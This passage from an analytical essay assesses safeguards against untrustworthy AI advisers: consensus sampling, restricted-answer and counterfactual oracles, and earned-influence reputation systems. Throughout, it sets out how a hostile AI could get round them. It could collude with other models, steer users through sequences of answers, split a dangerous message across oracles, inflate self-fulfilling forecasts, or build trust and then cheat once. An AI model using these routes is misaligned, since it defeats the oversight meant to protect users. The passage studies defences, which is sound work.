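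*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for performing badly when unsafe models collude, for example by giving very low probabilities to safe answers. It proposes a version called reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. If every round fails, this version returns one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. The table shows the paper's simulation results, with the share from unsafe models calculated as the remainder.

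| Method and setting | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, safe majority | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Reliable version, safe majority | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Original, with collusion | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Reliable version, with collusion | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The new version answers far more questions, but it also sends about twice as many answers from unsafe models. Which version is better depends on what the user does after an abstention. A patient who can consult a doctor instead may prefer the original. Someone who has to act on whatever answers they get may prefer the new version, because a smaller share of its answers come from unsafe models. That share is 17% for the new version and 28% for the original with a safe majority, and 32% and 92% with collusion.

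These figures from the simulations show which model wrote each answer, not how often users would come to harm. Consensus sampling can safely pass on a hostile model's answer if the honest models would probably have given it too.

The reliable version also weakens the guarantee. In the example with three advisers, all four draws come from the third adviser about once in 81 questions. The original method then abstains, but the reliable version has only C to choose from and sends it. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the extra risk from this final step as negligible, because the chance of needing it shrinks quickly with more rounds. It shrinks quickly only if the models overlap enough, and the original method's 72% abstention rate suggests that they often did not.

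### Shared biases and lone discoveries

Consensus can't remove a bias that the advisers share. If all three learned from the same misleading marketing and favour the same bank's funds, their agreement makes the recommendation more likely to reach the user. If two of the three are hostile and always recommend C while s is still 2, then with four rounds the method sends C 94% of the time and never sends the honest adviser's choice. Setting s to 1 would block C, but the method would then never answer.

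Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas a single jailbreak often works on many models.

The opposite problem arises when one adviser is right and the rest are wrong. If C is the treatment for a rare disease that only the third adviser has recognised, the patient will never hear of C. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the American standards agency NIST approved. It seemed the most elegant design available at the time, but years later it turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor for the National Security Agency.

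The limits also apply to each prompt separately. A hostile adviser with five choices on each of ten questions can choose among nearly 10 million sequences of answers, which gives it about 23 bits of control. The sequence it chooses could lead the user somewhere no honest adviser would, even if an honest adviser might have given any one of the answers.

### Choosing from a short list

Limiting an adviser to a few permitted answers reduces what it can communicate, even when there is no second adviser to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) discuss this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume the oracle is extremely intelligent and could persuade people to release it if it were free to write anything. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, such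 as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange.

Limiting the oracle to picking an item from a list removes flattery, threats, misleading explanations and hidden messages in long texts. But if the list contains two leases, a hostile oracle can still recommend the bad one every time. The list therefore limits the kinds of harm the oracle can do, but it doesn't separate the facts from the oracle's agenda.

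Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on rewards to make the oracle choose well. If the operators want to know which research project is most promising, they can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one. The reward must depend only on the current answer, because an oracle that also maximized later rewards could give a series of answers that were harmless individually but dangerous together.

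Two oracles could together send a dangerous message even if each one's part is short enough to seem safe. Suppose the operators believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could get 5 bits from each of two oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe if the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If the operators can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

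Sometimes an adviser's answer also changes the facts, so honest advisers could give different answers and each be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulate companies whose profits equal 70% of what they would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle forecasts a profit of 6 for a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true exactly, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to inflate its forecast.

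Their second design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to manipulate readers. It earns rewards only on occasional questions where nobody sees its answer, so it learns to forecast 6. But its published forecasts are wrong whenever people react to them.

A short list would also help consensus sampling, because differences in wording would no longer reduce the overlap between advisers who agree on an option. The list would keep hidden messages and persuasive explanations from the user, and comparing the advisers would limit how much any one of them could influence the choice. But with three advisers and s at 2, a correct answer could reach the user only if it was on the list and at least two advisers might have chosen it.

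## Can an adviser earn a larger budget by being right?

Consensus sampling would silence the only adviser to recognise a rare disease, even if that adviser had been right about the last fifty patients. Most people would see that record as a reason to listen. An influence budget could take the record into account by starting small and growing as the adviser's answers proved accurate.

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami devised a rule of this kind in 2007 for recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what others will like. Companies that want good ratings for their products can create fake accounts or pay real users, as some did on the news site Digg. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami's 2008 summary of their work, notes that most earlier defences tried to tell fake accounts from genuine ones. Their algorithm, the Influence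 Limiter, applies one rule to every account and works however few raters are honest.

### How a rater earns influence

Suppose a site predicts whether a customer will like each film. Ratings from other people arrive one at a time, and each can change the prediction. After the customer watches the film and gives a verdict, the site checks whether each rating moved the prediction toward that verdict or away from it. Raters who only repeat what the site already predicts don't change the prediction, so they earn nothing. The idea comes from prediction markets, where a trader profits only by moving the price in the right direction.

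For each rater, the Influence Limiter then enforces

largest possible harm on the next film ≤ past help − past harm + c/n.

Here n is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it is willing to accept from all of them. The right-hand side is the rater's credit, which is c/n for a newcomer.

Suppose the site measures error as the squared difference between its prediction and the verdict, counting "liked it" as 1 and "didn't" as 0. To limit the total damage from 100 fake accounts to 1 (the difference in error between a perfect prediction for one film and a completely wrong one), the site gives each new rater a starting credit of 0.01. Before it counts a new rater's opinion, the site always predicts a 50% chance that the customer will like the film. If the rater's influence were unlimited, a good rating would raise that to 90%.

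One simple way to obey the rule is to move the prediction by only a fraction of the full move, equal to the rater's credit. The full move can add at most 1 to the squared error, and a partial move adds at most that fraction of what the full move would add, so the harm stays within the credit. The table shows the results for a rater who praises several films in a row, all of which the customer turns out to like.

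| Film | Credit before the rating | Prediction after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 50.4% |
| 5 | 0.038 | 51.5% |
| 10 | 0.196 | 57.8% |
| 13 | 0.487 | 69.5% |
| 15 | 0.836 | 83.4% |
| 16 | 1.058 | 90% |

The rater's first opinion has almost no effect, but each success raises the rater's credit by up to 40%, and from the sixteenth film the limit no longer restricts the rater's influence. A mistake at the tenth film would cut the credit from 0.196 to 0.111, about what it was two films earlier.

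Suppose the account is fake, and its owner rated fifteen films honestly only to gain influence. The owner then praises a sixteenth film that the customer hates, which adds 0.56 to the site's error and cuts the account's credit to about 0.5. Each later lie does less harm than the one before, and the total harm can never exceed the 1.048 of help that the account gave earlier plus the 0.01 of credit it started with.

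### What the limit costs an honest rater

Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake accounts can do at most c of immediate damage in total across all items. They prove that the Influence Limiter achieves this under mild technical assumptions about the attack. The main step is to show that each account's harm exceeds its help by at most c/n, so n accounts can do net damage of at most c.

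Robustness alone is easy to get. As Resnick and Sami point out, a site could throw away every rating and make arbitrary recommendations, and nobody could manipulate it. The harder question is how much good information the limit wastes. They prove that the extra error from limiting an honest rater, added up over every item that person ever rates, is

O(log(n/c)),

meaning at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of n/c. In the film example, the rater could have reduced the site's error by 3.6 over the first fifteen films but reduced it by only 1.05, so the limit cost about 2.6. After that it costs nothing more. Guarding against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 would delay full influence until the thirtieth film and raise the total cost to about 5.8.

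A cleverer rule could not avoid this cost. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, prove that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard

Ω(log(n/c))

of information from each genuine rater, meaning at least some constant multiple of the same logarithm. The two constants differ, so a better algorithm might still reduce the waste, but only by a constant factor.

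The proof of the lower bound uses attackers who rate at random, because an expert with a short record looks just like a lucky guesser. Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 accounts and uses a coin toss to decide whether each one praises or pans a film. After five films, about 31 of the accounts will have been right every time. After ten, about one will. If each lucky guesser can do about 1 unit of damage once the site trusts it, a site that accepts 1 unit of total damage has to wait about log₂ 1,000 films, or about ten, before trusting anybody. With a million fake accounts, it would have to wait about 20. Experts have to wait too, because the site can't yet identify them.

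By a similar calculation, the site would need many more films, about 340, to distinguish an expert who is right only 60% of the time from 1,000 guessers. But each of this expert's ratings contains much less information than a perfect expert's, so the total information lost is about the same. The theorem therefore measures the loss in information rather than in number of ratings.

The logarithm has no upper limit, so no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, but it grows slowly enough that a recommender can survive very large attacks. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues describe a later system in which the number of bad recommendations also grows with the logarithm of the number of fake voters. They tested it on a year of data from Digg. With up to 10 billion fake voters on each article and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of its recommendations were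 bad. If the user had been using the system for a month before the attack began, about 4% were bad.

Yu and colleagues' system stops increasing its trust in anybody once the user gets enough help from voters it already trusts. This also holds back some honest newcomers, but they accept that any rule that withholds trust from fakes will do so. An AI adviser's budget could likewise grow only where the user's existing sources were inadequate.

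### A budget that doesn't stay small

The argument that a tightly capped adviser is useless holds for a small fixed budget, but not for one that a good record can enlarge. If a site permanently fixed every rater's influence at 5% of the full move, the expert in the example would provide about 8% of the help that an unrestricted expert could over 200 films. With the Influence Limiter, the expert would provide about 95%, and this share keeps rising with more films because the limiter reduces the expert's help only on the first fifteen.

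The protection is also different, because after the sixteenth film the rater can make the full move on any single prediction. Resnick and Sami contrast the Influence Limiter with a voting scheme by Wagman and Conitzer, which resembles an influence budget because it limits how much each participant can change the probabilities of the outcomes. A fixed limit like that protects every decision separately, whereas the Influence Limiter can give good raters more influence over time because it protects only the running total.

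### Keeping score for an AI adviser

The film site can score a rating because the customer eventually gives a verdict, which the site can compare with its predictions from before and after the rating. Some advice is just as easy to score. If the shopkeeper takes lease A and gets no repair bill, he knows lease B was the bad one. But a patient who has surgery never finds out what waiting would have done, and an adviser on retirement savings might need thirty years to earn its first credit.

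Missing verdicts can also keep a dishonest adviser from being caught. If a rater pans a film that the customer would have loved, the customer may never watch it, and the site won't discover the mistake. Resnick and Sami list correcting for this selection bias among their open problems. An AI adviser could steer users toward one supplier by recommending it only when its product was good and falsely warning them off its competitors the rest of the time. Users who heeded the warnings would check only the recommendations, which would look sound.

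The score also has to measure accuracy. Resnick and Sami show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly, because only accurate ratings earn credit. A film site is trying to predict the customer's opinion, but a shopkeeper's opinion of advice about a lease may have little to do with the repair bill. If approval set the budget, an adviser could earn credit through flattery as well as accuracy. An adviser like the one in Oberman's model, which gains approval as the user relies on it more, could also enlarge its budget by making the user more dependent.

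Another weakness is that the Influence Limiter counts only the immediate effect of each rating. Recommender systems usually calculate new predictions from all earlier ratings, so an attacker can choose a rating that is harmless now but distorts a prediction later. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more serious for recommenders than for prediction markets, because an attacker can easily work out how a well-known algorithm will respond.

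An adviser's earlier advice can make its later advice correct. Suppose it recommends accounting software to a shopkeeper that is good value but connects to only one bank. A year later it recommends that bank, which is by then the most convenient choice. Both recommendations earn credit, although the shopkeeper would have chosen a cheaper bank without the first. An auditor would need to compare whole sequences of decisions to notice this.

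### A good record and a large decision

Someone who plans to cheat once has a reason to be honest until then. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) restates a point from the economics of repeated games, that an agent can profit from building a reputation for being a type of agent that it is not.

How much an earned budget helps depends on the unit of credit. Suppose an adviser has helped the shopkeeper with 50 small purchases, saving him $50 each time, and he must now choose between the two leases. If the budget depends on the number of correct answers, the adviser gets full influence. It can then add $5,000 to his expected loss by recommending the bad lease, twice what it has saved him. If the budget depends on money saved, its credit is only $2,500 plus the starting allowance. It can then move his chance of choosing correctly from 50% to about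 75%, or to about 25% if it is dishonest. Counting in money keeps the guarantee intact, but it restricts the adviser on the decision where the shopkeeper most needs help.

Even then, the guarantee limits only net damage. An adviser that has made somebody $100,000 over ten years could lose all of it in one afternoon without breaking the rule. Some harms also can't be offset by gains elsewhere. No number of good restaurant tips makes up for a fatal prescription. An earned budget therefore needs a separate limit for decisions with very large or irreversible consequences.

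Resnick and Sami argue that attackers have no incentive to attack when the damage is limited. This is less certain for an adviser whose owner gains more than the user loses. A bad lease might cost the shopkeeper $5,000 and save a landlord from bankruptcy, in which case it would be worth giving years of honest advice for the chance to mislead the shopkeeper once.

The Influence Limiter keeps a separate record of each rater's effect on each target, which can be one customer or a group who all receive the same recommendations. If each user were a separate target, an AI adviser with a million users would have to earn its credit a million times, and every user would go through the early period when its influence is limited. Pooling the records would shorten that period, but the adviser could then offset serious harm to a few users with small benefits to everyone else. Resnick and Sami leave open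 how to combine records safely.

A developer could also replace the adviser that earned the record with a new version. If the new version inherits its predecessor's credit, it starts with influence it hasn't earned. If each version starts again from c/n, every update returns users to the limits of the starting budget, and those who get frequent updates might never get past them. The choice of n raises the same difficulty, since a company can launch the same system under many names.

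### Learning from other people's experience

A patient choosing a surgeon usually has no long history with that surgeon, but other patients do. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a method for such cases. Each round begins with a proposed interaction between two of N participants, such as a customer and a merchant, chosen at random or by a separate search program. The method determines whether they should go ahead, and each participant then reports how much they gained or lost, up to a maximum of ρ. Christiano compares the honest participants' total payoff with what they would have earned by always dealing with one another and never with anyone else.

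He proves that after T rounds they fall short of this benchmark by at most

O(ρ · (N · T²)^(1/3)),

however many dishonest participants there are and however they coordinate. If each participant has an average of k interactions, the shortfall per participant is of order k^(2/3), provided honest participants make up a fixed share of the community. A thousand times as many interactions therefore cost only a hundred times as much, and the average loss per interaction falls to a tenth. Unlike the Influence Limiter's cost, the total never stops growing. Christiano also proves that no method can bring the shortfall below the order of ρ · √(N · T) in the worst case.

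In Christiano's method, every pair starts with a probability of interacting of 1, which falls when the reports are bad. The Influence Limiter instead gives newcomers almost no influence until they have proved themselves. Christiano says that earlier work on limiting fake accounts, including the Influence Limiter, requires the same source to give useful feedback on many decisions. His method doesn't, but it limits the damage from each fake account less tightly, and he concedes that the limit is too weak to discourage people from creating many of them. One remedy he suggests is a deposit that newcomers get back if the interaction goes well.

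The method is far from practical use. Christiano estimates that it would need tens of thousands of interactions per user in a plausible setting where participants do each other favours, though better bounds might reduce this to hundreds. It also depends on honest participants reporting their results truthfully, even though each could gain in the short term by understating them.

Christiano's analysis also assumes that interactions happen one at a time, with each report arriving before the next decision. If k interactions happen at once, the loss under his method can grow in proportion to k. This is a serious problem for a reputation system covering AI advisers, because one adviser can advise a million people on the same morning. If it has waited until that morning to misuse its reputation, all of them will have received the advice before the first bad report arrives.
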